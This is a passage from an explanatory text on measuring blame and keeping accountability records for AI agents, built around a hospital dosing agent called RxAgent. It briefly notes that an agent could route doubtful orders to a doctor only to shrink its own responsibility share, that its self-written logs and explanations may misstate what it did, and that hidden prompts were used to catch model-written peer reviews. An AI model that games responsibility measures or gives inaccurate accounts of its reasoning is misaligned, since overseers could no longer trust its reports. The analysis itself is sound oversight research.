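If the result is negative, δ is 0. With the earlier probabilities, if Haas approves a wrong dose, the probability that it goes out is 0.99, because it is stopped only if both colleagues object. If she objects, it goes out only if both colleagues approve, which has a probability of 0.81. Therefore δ = 0.99 − 0.81 = 0.18.

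Cost can reduce blame. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, people do not usually blame Bob for Tom's death, even though his choice made all the difference. The degree of blameworthiness relative to the alternative is:

δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The number N must be higher than the cost of any available action, and the larger N is, the less cost reduces blameworthiness. If objecting takes Haas 2 more units of time and trouble than approving and N is 10, her blameworthiness is 0.18 × 8/10 = 0.144. If N is 4, it is 0.09. If she has several alternatives, her blameworthiness is the highest result among them. The definition does not set N, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice is somewhat subjective.

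The calculation assumes that the dose was wrong. If Haas thought there was only a 1% chance of that, her blameworthiness would drop from 0.144 to 0.00144. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who honestly believes a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read a warning about patients with heart conditions. To avoid excusing him so easily, they would use the probability of harm he should have assigned after reading the warning. In Haas's case, the committee has to decide what a reasonable reviewer would have noticed in the chart, and this decision will usually affect the result far more than the arithmetic.

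This definition also has a problem with groups. If each reviewer was justifiably certain that the other two would approve, no single objection could have made a difference, and all three have a blameworthiness of 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the similar example of a fishing fleet. Each crew expects the others to overfish, so each has little blame for the collapse of the stock, but the fleet could have prevented it and has a blameworthiness close to 1. They suggest that Chockler and Halpern's measure could help divide the group's blame among its members, but leave the details to further research.

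In an even harder case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, unaware that Black was waiting to persuade him to shoot Smith if he didn't use the poison. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones has a blameworthiness of 0 for a death he caused and intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, partly because nobody is ever certain to succeed, and any doubt about Black makes Jones blameworthy to some degree. They also treat blameworthiness as only one part of moral responsibility, alongside causation and intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. Jones intended Smith's death by this test, but the reviewers did not intend the patient's injury.

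A committee that stored only the blameworthiness score would lose this distinction and give every reviewer an incentive to argue that the others would have approved anyway.

### Dividing responsibility, and choosing in order to avoid it

An insurer often needs to divide responsibility into shares that add up to the total. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) calculate these shares using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow and will crash if neither stops. The first car's brakes fail with probability 0.2 and the second car's with probability 0.6.

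Suppose neither car brakes. For each group of cars, Mu and Najib calculate how likely a crash would have been if that group had acted as it did and all the others had done their best to prevent it:

| Cars that act as they did | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the first | 0.6 |
| Only the second | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

A car's share is the average amount it adds to these probabilities across the possible orders in which the cars join the group. The first car adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 if it joins first and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it joins last, so its share is 0.64. The second car's share is 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88, which is all of the avoidable risk, since the probability of a crash was 0.12 even with both cars braking. Agents that contribute equally get equal shares, and an agent that contributes nothing gets none.

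For the three reviewers, any two approvals are sufficient to release the dose, and the method gives each reviewer a share of 1/3.

The first car has the larger share of responsibility because it had better brakes and could have done more to prevent the crash. That seems right for two drivers who meet at a junction, but it would be a bad rule for a manufacturer, because a car with no working brakes would have a share of 0. The model can assign fault to whoever sent such a car onto the road only if it starts earlier and includes that decision.

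Mu and Najib also ask how agents will behave if they take their future share into account. Each agent's utility is its expected payoff minus its share of responsibility multiplied by a weight, λ. For the cars, the same formula gives these shares:

| What the cars do | Crash probability | First car's share | Second car's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither brakes | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Only the first brakes | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
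| Only the second brakes | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Both brake | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that driving on saves each car time worth 2 units, that λ is 10, and that nothing else affects their choices. The first car would lose at least 4.8 units by driving on, so it brakes whatever the other does. The second car then loses only 0.8 units by driving on, less than the 2 it saves, so it drives on. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither car can do better by changing only its own choice. The risk of a crash is 20%, although the cars could have reduced it to 12%. If λ were 30, the second car would lose 2.4 units by driving on, so it would brake too.

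Agents that weigh responsibility can therefore still take avoidable risks, and the designer who sets λ decides how large those risks are. If RxAgent worked this way, the hospital would need to know its λ just as it needs to know the agent's error rate. The agent might also learn to pass doubtful orders to Haas only because this lowers its own share. Mu and Najib show that a program can compute such equilibria with moderate memory, though possibly not quickly. They do not claim that their shares capture moral responsibility.

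### Whoever draws the model affects the answer

The calculations for the reviewers left out RxAgent. If the committee includes its proposal as a fourth choice, the results change:

| Method | Only the reviewers in the model | RxAgent included |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 for each reviewer | 1 for RxAgent, 1/2 for each reviewer |
| Counterfactual responsibility | Nobody | RxAgent, which could have proposed the right dose |
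| Shapley share | 1/3 for each reviewer | 1/2 for RxAgent, 1/6 for each reviewer |

The responsibility gap disappears in the second row only because the formula assigns a share of responsibility to RxAgent, a program that, according to Porter and colleagues, cannot bear it. A lawyer for the reviewers would want RxAgent in the model because including it halves the reviewers' shares. If the committee replaces RxAgent with the organisation that configured it, the numbers stay the same, but RxAgent's share goes to a party that can pay.

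The way a model represents events can also change which actions count as causes and which outcomes count as intended. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Chockler and Halpern show that if the model contains only the two throws, both are causes. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw is a cause. When a person diverts a runaway trolley so that it hits one man and stops before reaching five others, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that she intended to hit him but not to kill him. If the model treats the hit and the death as a single event, the definition implies that she intended his death.

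The list of options is the easiest part to manipulate. Haas's blameworthiness was 0.144 when she could only approve or object. If somebody points out that she could also have telephoned the ward to have the drug held, which would certainly have worked at a cost 6 units higher than approving, δ for this alternative is 0.99. Her blameworthiness almost triples to 0.99 × 4/10 = 0.396, although her conduct and knowledge haven't changed.

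For a learned system, there may be no agreed list of the actions it could have taken. A reviewer votes yes or no, but an agent built on a language model can produce any text, including a request for help, a warning or a different dose. Saying that it "could have" asked for a kidney test could mean that the program was technically able to write the request, that it would have done so after a slightly different prompt, or that it would have done so after different training. Each reading gives a different set of alternatives, and there is no formula for choosing between them.

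Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that people may disagree about the right model. The methods at least reveal what the disagreement is about. Two committee members arguing about whether Haas was responsible may find, once they use a model, that they agree about everything except whether a reviewer should have thought of telephoning. They can also run the calculation under several reasonable models and rely only on findings that hold in all of them. Chockler and Halpern mention a version of their definition of cause that excludes unreasonable contingencies.

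The committee can avoid some of the trouble with learned systems by applying the methods to the people around RxAgent. The hospital had a short list of options: not using the agent for this drug, setting a maximum dose, or requiring only one objection to stop an order. The committee can then model the agent's behaviour as an error rate from tests instead of a set of choices. This gives an answer about the hospital's responsibility, which is usually the answer the committee can act on. The approach works less well for the developer, whose options during training are nearly as hard to list as the agent's.

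The ward could also agree on a standard list of options before anything goes wrong, so that nobody can tailor it to a particular colleague. Its knowledge base already contains much of the material. Permissions and powers show what each agent could do, and dated records show what was on whose screen. An OWL reasoner cannot carry out the comparison with what might have happened, so a separate program has to build the model, calculate the result and store it:

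```
finding9   is a         ResponsibilityFinding
finding9   actor        haas
finding9   sense        causal
finding9   occurrence   releaseOfOrder31
finding9   method       degreeOfResponsibility
finding9   value        0.5
finding9   usesModel    reviewModel2
reviewModel2   drawnBy      safetyCommittee
reviewModel2   leavesOut    rxAgentProposal
```

A SHACL shape can require every finding to include the sense of "responsible" used, the method and the model. A lawyer who reads 0.5 in the record can then see that it is a degree of causal responsibility, not half of the blame, and can ask the committee why it left out RxAgent's proposal.

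## Keeping records and giving accounts

The committee's calculations depended on what RxAgent had read in the chart on the day in question, what Haas had on her screen, and who approved what and when. An inquiry gets such facts from provenance, a record of which agents and activities produced a given result. The ward has to collect this record before anybody knows there will be an inquiry.

### One medication order in PROV-O

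The usual ontology for provenance is W3C's *PROV-O* (2013), which has three main classes. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a document. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. Here is order 17, with the times shortened:

```
:proposing17 a prov:Activity ;
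    prov:used              :chartAt0908 ;
    prov:generated         :proposal17 ;
    prov:endedAtTime       "09:10" ;
    prov:wasAssociatedWith :rxAgent .
:proposal17 a prov:Entity ;
    prov:value             "5 mg" .
:approving17 a prov:Activity ;
    prov:used              :proposal17 ;
    prov:generated         :approvedOrder17 ;
    prov:endedAtTime       "09:40" ;
    prov:qualifiedAssociation [
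        a prov:Association ;
        prov:agent   :haas ;
        prov:hadRole :approver ;
        prov:hadPlan :approvalProcedure ] .
:dispensing17 a prov:Activity ;
    prov:used              :approvedOrder17 ;
    prov:wasAssociatedWith :lund .
:rxAgent a prov:SoftwareAgent ;
    prov:actedOnBehalfOf   :haas .
:haas a prov:Person ;
    prov:actedOnBehalfOf   :hospital .
```

A query can start at the dispensing and follow `used` and `generated` back to the chart. The chart changes all day, so the record refers to a snapshot from 09:08. If a kidney result arrived at 09:25, an investigator can see that RxAgent did not have it. The record lists only the proposal as an input to the approval. Haas may also have opened the chart, but nobody recorded it, and under the open-world assumption the missing triple doesn't show that she approved the dose without looking at the chart.

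PROV-O offers a short and a long form for most relations. Lund's part in the dispensing is recorded in the short form, as a single triple. Haas's part in the approval is recorded in the long form, as a separate node that can also hold her role and the procedure she followed. If she had changed the dose to 2.5 mg, `wasRevisionOf` could link her version to the agent's, and the record would keep both.

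The relation `actedOnBehalfOf` does not specify who bears responsibility or to what degree. In W3C's example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for the university, and all of them are responsible in some way. The short form also omits the activity, so the triple about RxAgent and Haas appears to cover everything the agent has done, including its work for other doctors. The long form, `qualifiedDelegation`, can limit the delegation to one activity.

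W3C describes this relation as expressing the accountability of one agent towards another, but the triple includes neither a right to demand an explanation nor a remedy. PROV-O also counts running software as an agent, and it defines an agent as something that bears some responsibility. The ward can avoid confusion by reading "responsibility" in PROV-O as involvement and recording findings about degrees of responsibility in separate nodes.

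### Planned records and actual records

PROV-O has a class for plans but no detailed vocabulary for what a plan contains, so the ward cannot use it to list the records it expects. *A Semantic Framework to Support AI System Accountability and Audit*, by Naja, Markovic and colleagues, extends PROV-O with two ontologies that supply this vocabulary. The System Accountability Ontology (SAO) covers computer systems in general, and RAInS, named after the project Realising Accountable Intelligent Systems, adds terms for systems that use machine learning. Both separate an accountability plan, which specifies what people must document, from an accountability trace, which contains what they did document. The plan has to come first because some evidence cannot be collected later. For example, a driverless car can save its sensor readings from a crash only if somebody built that function beforehand.

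Suppose the hospital requires the chief pharmacist to set a maximum dose for each high-risk drug before RxAgent may propose doses of it. With names simplified, the plan and the trace look like this:

```
setMaxDose        a                       AccountableAction
setMaxDose        hasOutputVariable       maxDoseDecision
setMaxDose        hasPermittedAgent       chiefPharmacist
maxDoseDecision   a                       AccountableResult

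record44          a                       InformationRealization
record44          correspondsToVariable   maxDoseDecision
chiefPharmacist   isAccountableFor        record44
```

The first four triples belong to the plan and the last three to the trace. A short query finds planned results that have no record:

```
SELECT ?result WHERE {
  ?result a :AccountableResult .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ?record :correspondsToVariable ?result } }
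```

If nobody has set a maximum dose, the query returns `maxDoseDecision`, so the hospital can find the omission before the agent proposes ten times the right dose. A similar query can check whether the person accountable for the record is the one the plan permits.

The plan can also distinguish between people who worked on the same component at different stages. In a design specification, the designers state what they think a model will be able to do. The finished model may do less than they expected, and the developers are then accountable for the record of what they built.

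Naja, Markovic and colleagues (2022), in *Using Knowledge Graphs to Unlock Practical Collection, Integration, and Audit*, collected 127 competency questions to decide what such records should contain. They took many from regulators, professional bodies and academic papers, then looked for omissions by working through the cases of driverless cars, cancer detection from images and loan approvals. The questions they added were mostly about people: who approved each component, who checked that it complied with the law, and who was responsible for each result. They also added questions about whether the builders departed from the design and why. Investigators looking into RxAgent would want to know these things at least as much as the size of its training data.

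Naja and colleagues compared the ontology with Datasheets, Model Cards and FactSheets, three widely used formats for documenting datasets, models and AI services, and reported that it covers what they cover and more. This is unsurprising, since all three were among the sources of their questions. A more important difference is that people fill in Datasheets and FactSheets as free text, so software cannot easily check whether anybody answered a critical question. Naja and colleagues also built a prototype tool, the Accountability Fabric, for writing plans and managing traces. The comparison of coverage does not show whether busy developers would keep the records up to date or whether auditors would find faults sooner.

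RAInS at first covered only a system's design, and the 2022 version added its implementation. According to *The RAInS Ontology* by Naja, Markovic and Edwards, version 3.0 adds deployment and operation, which are the stages a hospital controls when it buys an agent from a supplier.

### Prompts and model calls

The activity `proposing17` hides everything that happened between reading the chart and producing a dose. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend the PROV standard to these inner steps. CCAI's traces link an output to a task and its contributors, whereas PROV-AGENT also records each tool the agent ran, each call to a model, and the prompt and response:

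```
proposing17   a                 AgentTool
proposing17   wasInformedBy     modelCall17
modelCall17   a                 AIModelInvocation
modelCall17   used              prompt17
modelCall17   used              doseModel
modelCall17   generated         response17
response17    wasAttributedTo   rxAgent
```

This information is recorded automatically. A programmer marks each tool with a line of code, and an open-source system called Flowcept stores the tool's inputs and outputs. A wrapper around the language model captures the prompt, the response and settings such as temperature (which controls how much the output varies), but only for calls made through the wrapper.

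Souza and colleagues developed the system for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, a physics model predicts the results of possible settings for the next layers, and another program scores them. A language model, GPT-4o, then chooses which settings to use. Each choice influences the next, so one mistake can affect thousands of layers.

Souza and colleagues evaluated the system with five example queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. One query retrieves the prompt and response behind a surprising choice at layer 2. Another traces a faulty decision back to its source and then finds everything it affected. The queries show that the data are connected correctly, but Souza and colleagues don't report measurements of speed or storage, or compare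 how quickly engineers find errors with and without the system.

*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), in its synthesis of earlier research, describes how errors can grow and become hard to detect and attribute when one agent's output becomes another's input. PROV-AGENT's tracing in both directions mainly helps with attribution, since somebody has to notice a faulty decision before tracing it.

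Another query is meant to retrieve the reasoning behind a decision, and its results include the model's response. If RxAgent writes that it chose 5 mg because of the patient's age, the committee has a record of that explanation but doesn't know whether age determined the dose, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't match the computation behind its answer.

### Information, debate and judgment

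The committee could have all these records and still hold nobody to account. Cranefield and Oren reviewed what accountability means in several disciplines and found little agreement. One survey they cite counted 113 conceptions of it in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations alone. There is a small common core, however: an agent that performs tasks for others has to answer for its conduct afterwards to those with a legitimate claim. Cranefield and Oren adopt three phases from the public administration scholar Thomas Schillemans:

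1. Information: the account-giver reports what it did.
2. Debate: the account-taker asks questions, and the account-giver explains and defends its conduct.
3. Judgment: the account-taker decides whether the conduct was acceptable and whether to impose a sanction.

They add that, after judgment, the account-taker can also have the original failure put right, require compensation, or change procedures so that it does not happen again.

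The two histories of the word "account" help to explain why records are not enough. Stewards of ancient estates kept financial accounts, which auditors checked against clear standards. Elected officials in Athens had to justify their conduct ten times a year to an assembly, where citizens could also dispute the standards. Provenance, like the steward's books, supplies most of the information phase, but the debate needs somebody who can justify a choice.

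Cranefield and Oren illustrate the phases with a fictional earthquake. A ground robot, S1, is taking supplies to a zone where another robot, C3, is rescuing casualties. S1 is blocking C3's way, so it agrees to take a different route, which will take an hour longer. On the new route, an obstacle missing from S1's map delays the delivery by several more hours. The wounded get much worse, and the human operator demands an account.

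S1 presents its planned path. The operator asks why it did not go directly, and S1 replies that C3 was in the way. C3 confirms that it was on a high-priority rescue, and the operator accepts this explanation. The operator then asks S1 why it did not request a special mapping flight. A rule allowed such flights only for missions with a priority above 5 and a map at least a day old. S1's mission met the priority requirement, but its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the minimum map age to one hour, orders more frequent mapping and sends a large drone with the supplies.

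The decisive answer concerns a flight that S1 rejected. A provenance record of its journey would contain the route and the obstacle, but not the rejected option. Cranefield and Oren therefore want an agent to keep a fuller trace of each task, with the relevant state of the world at every decision, the options it considered, its reasons for choosing one and the result. They leave open what counts as relevant and how much detail to store. A trace may also contain private information about people involved in other tasks. RxAgent handles many patients at once, and a committee investigating one order should not see all their charts. The committee would also learn little from several thousand log entries, so the agent or another program has to select and summarise them, and the committee has to be able to ask for more.

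The remedies in the scenario create new problems. The operator postpones the drones' maintenance to map more often, and a few days later several drones stop working. The operator's supervisor demands an account from the operator and requires anyone who wants to reduce maintenance to consult a technician first. Cranefield and Oren warn that repeated inquiries can add layers of bureaucracy in this way. The scenario is invented, so it illustrates how accountability might improve a team but does not show that it does.

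### Accountability agreements between agents

The closest thing to a working implementation that Cranefield and Oren describe comes from Matteo Baldoni and colleagues. They began with five principles that a system of software agents must satisfy before anybody can determine who is accountable in it:

| Principle | If RxAgent joined the ward under it |
|---|---|
| Agents interact within an organisation | It works on orders only as part of the ward's system |
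| An agent joins by taking on a role | It becomes the order assistant |
| It knows the role's powers beforehand | It learns that it may issue renewals but not new orders |
| It is accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted | It accepts the goal of renewing routine orders by eight |
| It may state what resources it needs, which the organisation may or may not provide | It asks for kidney results by seven |

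Under the fifth principle, if RxAgent says it needs only the kidney results and the hospital provides them, the agent is accountable for late renewals even if the goal was impossible from the start. This is because it declared the goal possible by stating its needs. Designers therefore have a reason to make agents check a goal before accepting it. Baldoni and colleagues call the principles necessary but not sufficient.

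In later work they added accountability agreements, a special kind of norm. An agreement names an account-giver, an account-taker and a task. It also gives the condition under which the account-taker may ask for an account and one or more templates for the reply:

```
agreement5   accountGiver   rxAgent
agreement5   accountTaker   haas
agreement5   task           routineRenewals
agreement5   condition      renewalNotIssuedByEight
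agreement5   template       eventsSinceRequest
```

If a renewal has not gone out by eight, Haas may ask why, and RxAgent replies with a sequence of events, such as "renewal due 07:10, kidney result requested 07:11, no result by 08:00". If LabAgent was responsible for part of the task, RxAgent can include LabAgent's account in its own. The agreements form a tree, which an agent can use to put together an account of a whole workflow. Designers can also attach a recovery strategy to an unexpected event, such as asking a second laboratory. Baldoni and colleagues implemented this as an extension of JaCaMo, a platform for programming multi-agent systems.

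Cranefield and Oren judge that the agreements implement only the information phase. A single sequence of events may be enough when one team designed all the agents and the agents share a view of the task. It would not have been enough for the earthquake operator, who needed several follow-up questions to reach the rule about old maps. The recovery strategies resemble remedies, but the designers choose them in advance, and they repair the task without anyone judging an agent's conduct.

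### Party to accountability or only its object

Both groups treat software agents as able to owe someone an account. Cranefield and Oren think most research wrongly treats AI systems only as objects of accountability, which people track, explain and constrain. They want agents that can also give accounts, demand them from others and change their behaviour as a result. Such agents are most needed in open systems, where agents belong to different organisations and may have no agreed protocol. RxAgent and LabAgent, for instance, have different owners, and no single designer can settle in advance everything they may have to explain to each other. Cranefield and Oren also expect a rational agent to prioritise goals for which it could face sanctions. People under scrutiny tend to avoid risk and change, but Cranefield and Oren think agents designed to reason about accountability would not have this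 weakness.

Naja and colleagues assume the opposite, that AI systems are not legally responsible or liable, so the people and organisations who created them or influenced their behaviour should be accountable. They treat accountability as the ability to inspect and question a system, and they require records to identify individual people at every stage. A detailed log of RxAgent's actions would therefore be inadequate if it left out who approved the agent for use.

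Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, accepts that an AI system may be a collaborator as well as a tool, provided that people keep leadership and ultimate authority. He takes seriously critics' fear that treating AI as a teammate will weaken human oversight.

RxAgent can report, answer questions and carry out some remedies. It can prepare a corrected order, and the hospital can change its rules so that the mistake does not recur, but compensation has to come from the hospital. A sanction could affect RxAgent only if its designers gave it something to lose, as with Mu and Najib's agents, which count responsibility as a cost. An agent built on a language model may have no such fixed quantity.

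It is harder to accept an agent that judges people. Cranefield and Oren's proposal includes agents that pass judgment on others, though in their scenario a person does all the judging. Xu's condition would allow RxAgent to question LabAgent, and perhaps to ask Haas why she changed a dose, but not to impose a remedy on her. The ward's ontology can represent this position with two relations:

```
rxAgent   rendersAccountTo   safetyCommittee
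haas      accountableTo      safetyCommittee
```

A query for everybody whom the committee may sanction uses only the second relation, so it does not return a program.

### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act holds people and organisations accountable by placing duties on providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name, and on deployers, who use one in their work. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

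Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. If the hospital made Haas answer for renewals she could not see or stop, that would be hard to reconcile with these duties.

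These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). RxAgent would probably fall under the later date if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

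Two vocabularies help describe a system in the Act's terms. Delaram Golpayegani, Harshvardhan Pandit and Dave Lewis created the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), which has classes for an AI system's purpose, its provider and deployer, and its risks, their consequences and the controls against them. They used SHACL shapes to check whether a described system falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories. The Data Privacy Vocabulary, which a W3C community group maintains, began with data protection law and now has extensions for AI and for the Act. The hospital could use these vocabularies to record that it is RxAgent's deployer and that Haas's review is a control against wrong doses. It would still need PROV-O or a similar format to record the events themselves.

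The Act does not guarantee a useful log, though. It lists what the logs of remote biometric identification systems must contain at minimum, including who verified a match, but sets no such minimum for a system like RxAgent.

### Where records fail

Many gaps come from changes that seem too small to record. In one of W3C's examples, a journalist, Derek, corrects a spelling mistake in a blog post and does not record the activity that produced the new version, because the change is minimal. On a ward, an equally small edit, from 5 mg to 50 mg, increases a dose tenfold. A misspelled identifier causes another gap in the standard's first example, where Derek acts on behalf of `natonal_newspaper_inc` but the newspaper's details belong to `national_newspaper_inc`. A reasoner reports no error and infers a second agent about which nothing else is known. A SHACL shape could catch this by requiring that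 every agent someone acts for be recorded as a person or an organisation.

A complete log can still be unreliable if the system under review wrote it. PROV-O groups statements into bundles, and a bundle can have its own provenance, including its author. In the blog example, the editing software writes the bundle that describes its own part in publishing the post. If RxAgent kept its log this way, a fault that made it skip part of a chart might also make it skip the log entry. Flowcept is safer in this respect because its code, not the language model, records the exchange. But that code runs inside the agent's own program, so the ward should also keep logs from the ordering system and the pharmacy, each as a separate bundle. An order that reached the pharmacy but is missing from RxAgent's log would then stand out.

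People also leave things out when being honest could hurt them. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) discusses an interview study by Xiao and colleagues in Chinese newsrooms. Journalists there widely used generative AI but often kept quiet about it because colleagues might take it for laziness or weak editing. Detailed tracing can make this worse by giving people a reason to use private tools that leave no record. A doctor who expects criticism for asking RxAgent too many questions may ask a chatbot on her phone instead.

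Ye's main argument is about what he calls contribution dissolution, in which the contributions of people and AI can no longer be separated. Suppose Haas asks RxAgent for options, it suggests giving more weight to kidney function, she sets an upper limit, and it rewrites the plan to fit. She then signs for 5 mg. The record may contain every message, but it does not show whether she judged the dose to be right or just let the agent's suggestion stand. Ye calls the result an unowned judgment if no person or institution is prepared to stand behind it.

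Ye's clearest case is peer review. A reviewer may submit a criticism that a language model wrote. This can be acceptable if she has assessed it independently and can defend it, but not if she cannot explain it, and both cases can leave the same trace. In 2026 the machine-learning conference ICML prohibited language models in one of its reviewing tracks, used hidden prompts to find violations, and rejected hundreds of submissions over reviews that appeared to break the rule. Ye objects that detecting a model's use does not establish which judgments the reviewer handed over to it.

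He proposes checkpoints for judgment ownership. An institution picks the decisions that matter most, and for each one someone must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and take responsibility for corrections. The institution doesn't need a complete record of every prompt. Approving a dose is an obvious checkpoint for the ward, and the hospital could ask Haas to enter her reason in her own words.

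Haas could still paste in RxAgent's explanation, and the record would look the same. The debate phase is a better test, because the committee can ask her why she did not halve the dose. Ye's position paper has no data of its own, so nobody yet knows whether such checkpoints would make people think harder or just become a formality. The checkpoints would also be unfair to Haas if she had only twenty seconds for each order, so the ward should record how many orders were waiting when she approved one.

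## Testing an ontology and connecting it to a working team

Before anyone relies on a count of the orders waiting when Haas approved one, somebody has to test whether the knowledge base can produce it. Ontology engineers turn the competency question into a query and run it on a few invented orders for which they already know the answer. This query counts the doses that RxAgent had proposed before 09:40 and that nobody had approved by then (times shortened):

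```
SELECT (COUNT(?proposal) AS ?waiting) WHERE {
  ?proposal a :DoseProposal ; :proposedAt ?t .
  FILTER ( ?t < "09:40" )
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ?approval a :Approval ; :ofProposal ?proposal ;
              :approvedAt ?u .
    FILTER ( ?u <= "09:40" ) } }
```

| Test order | What happened | Waiting at 09:40? | Counted by the query? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Proposed 08:50, approved 09:15 | No | No |
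| 15 | Proposed 09:05, no decision yet | Yes | Yes |
| 16 | Proposed 09:08, rejected 09:20 | No | Yes (wrong) |
| 19 | Proposed 09:50 | No | No |

The query returns two instead of one because the ward's ontology has a term for approvals but none for rejections, so a rejected order looks like it is still waiting. The ward can fix this by adding a class for decisions that includes both approvals and rejections.

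Passing such a test shows that the ontology has the terms a question needs and that the query works on the chosen cases. A case nobody thought of, such as a patient who went home before Haas decided, can still produce a wrong count. The test also can't show that the developers asked the right questions.

### Consistency, known mistakes and expert review

In a consistency check, a reasoner determines whether all of an ontology's axioms can be true together. Almeida and colleagues checked gUFO with the reasoner HermiT and found it consistent. This is a weak test, since an ontology with no axioms would also pass. A consistent ontology can also contain a class that can never have a member. If a developer makes AutomatedApprover a subclass of both AISystem and Person, no contradiction appears until somebody enters an automated approver. Reasoners can list such classes, so developers should check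 that list too. Neither check finds axioms with the wrong meaning, and several of those remained in the driving ontology.

Other tools scan for common mistakes in ontologies. Almeida and colleagues used an online scanner called OOPS!, which gave 39 warnings about gUFO: one class that seemed unconnected to the rest, four properties with no stated domain or range, and 34 relations with no declared inverse. They attribute all 39 to deliberate choices or limits of the scanner. For example, one of the four properties inherits its range from a more general property, but the scanner doesn't infer this. A person therefore has to review the warnings, and a scan without any is little evidence that the definitions are right.

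gUFO's SHACL constraints look for deeper faults. If the ward labels Dispenser as a role but forgets to place it under Person, a constraint reports that nothing determines what sort of thing a dispenser is. This works only on a complete ontology.

Expert review is the best way to find axioms that are well formed but false. A pharmacist who reads "a routine renewal has the same drug and the same dose" may ask whether "dose" includes how often the patient takes it. But reviewers overlook errors, particularly in a long list of axioms that all sound reasonable. The hospital could instead give two pharmacists the same 50 real orders, have each sort them into new orders and routine renewals, and compare their answers with the ontology's. If the pharmacists disagree with each other, the term is probably too vague, as "stable patient" still is.

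All these methods, including the simulation used for ONTrust, test the ontology as a description. An ontology could pass them all and still slow the ward down, because someone has to enter all the facts it needs.

### The cost of reasoning

A correct ontology is also of little use if its answers arrive too late. Checking consistency in OWL 2 DL, the full version of the language that reasoners support, is N2EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, the time it takes grows at least doubly exponentially with the size of the ontology. If a problem of size n took 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps and a computer did a billion steps a second, a problem of size 5 would take about four seconds and one of size 6 almost 600 years.

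Such cases are rare, and reasoners deal with many large ontologies quickly. The trouble is that nobody can easily tell in advance whether a new axiom will make the next check much slower. W3C therefore defines three restricted versions of OWL 2, called profiles, in which the time for standard tasks such as checking consistency grows only polynomially:

| Profile | Suited to | Something the ward could no longer state |
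|---|---|---|
| OWL 2 EL | Very large class hierarchies, such as medical terminologies | Every order concerns exactly one patient |
| OWL 2 QL | Queries over large databases | `subDelegationOf` is transitive |
| OWL 2 RL | Rules applied to recorded facts | Every released new order has the approval of some doctor |

The loss is sometimes small. The ward's four original axioms all fit in EL. RL excludes the fourth, which let a reasoner infer an approval that nobody had recorded, so on this ward the restriction would do more good than harm. Losing the rule about one patient per order matters more, but a SHACL shape can check it instead.

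The ward can also choose when to run the reasoner. It could have all drugs and order types classified overnight, leaving only a short query when RxAgent tries to issue a renewal. This is safe for facts that rarely change, such as which drugs are antibiotics. But the guard has to check facts that can change quickly, such as a patient's condition, at each renewal, because a conclusion at six in the morning that a patient is stable may be false once the kidney result arrives at ten past eight.

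The guard also needs a time limit for each check. If a check has not finished after two seconds, it is still unclear whether the order breaks a rule, so the guard should treat this differently from a check that found no violation. For most drugs, the guard can hold the order and call a doctor, with the same exception for adrenaline as before.

### A social layer for autonomous systems

An ontology affects a team only if something passes its terms between the people and the machines. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, designed software called the Social Artificial Intelligence Layer (SAIL) to do this. It sits between people and systems that can already do a task, such as drones that plan their own routes, and adds teamwork skills.

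People and machines exchange messages in a dedicated language. If the ward used it, Haas could send RxAgent this one:

```
performative   Propose
sender         haas
receiver       rxAgent
content        prohibited(issueRenewal(insulin))
ontology       wardOntology
```

Four more fields link the message to a protocol, a conversation and any earlier message it answers. The performative specifies the sender's purpose, such as informing, querying, requesting or proposing. The ontology field identifies the vocabulary that gives the content its meaning. A general ontology supplies terms such as actor, plan, goal and action, and a second ontology adds terms specific to the domain.

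Haas's message proposes a work agreement, similar to Chopra and Singh's commitments, which the receiver may accept or reject. Van Diggelen and colleagues want machines to be able to object to orders because a drone may have information its commander lacks, such as that its battery is low or the route home is under fire. On a ward, RxAgent should be able to reply that it cannot carry out a task, but it should not be free to reject a prohibition.

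RxAgent's program has no built-in idea of what `prohibited` means. In SAIL, a semantic anchor connects each term in a message to something in the machine's own software. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that repeatedly turns left, turns right and drives straight on. To let people forbid left turns, a developer adds a variable to the vehicle's program, which now turns left only if the variable is true, and writes this anchor:

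```
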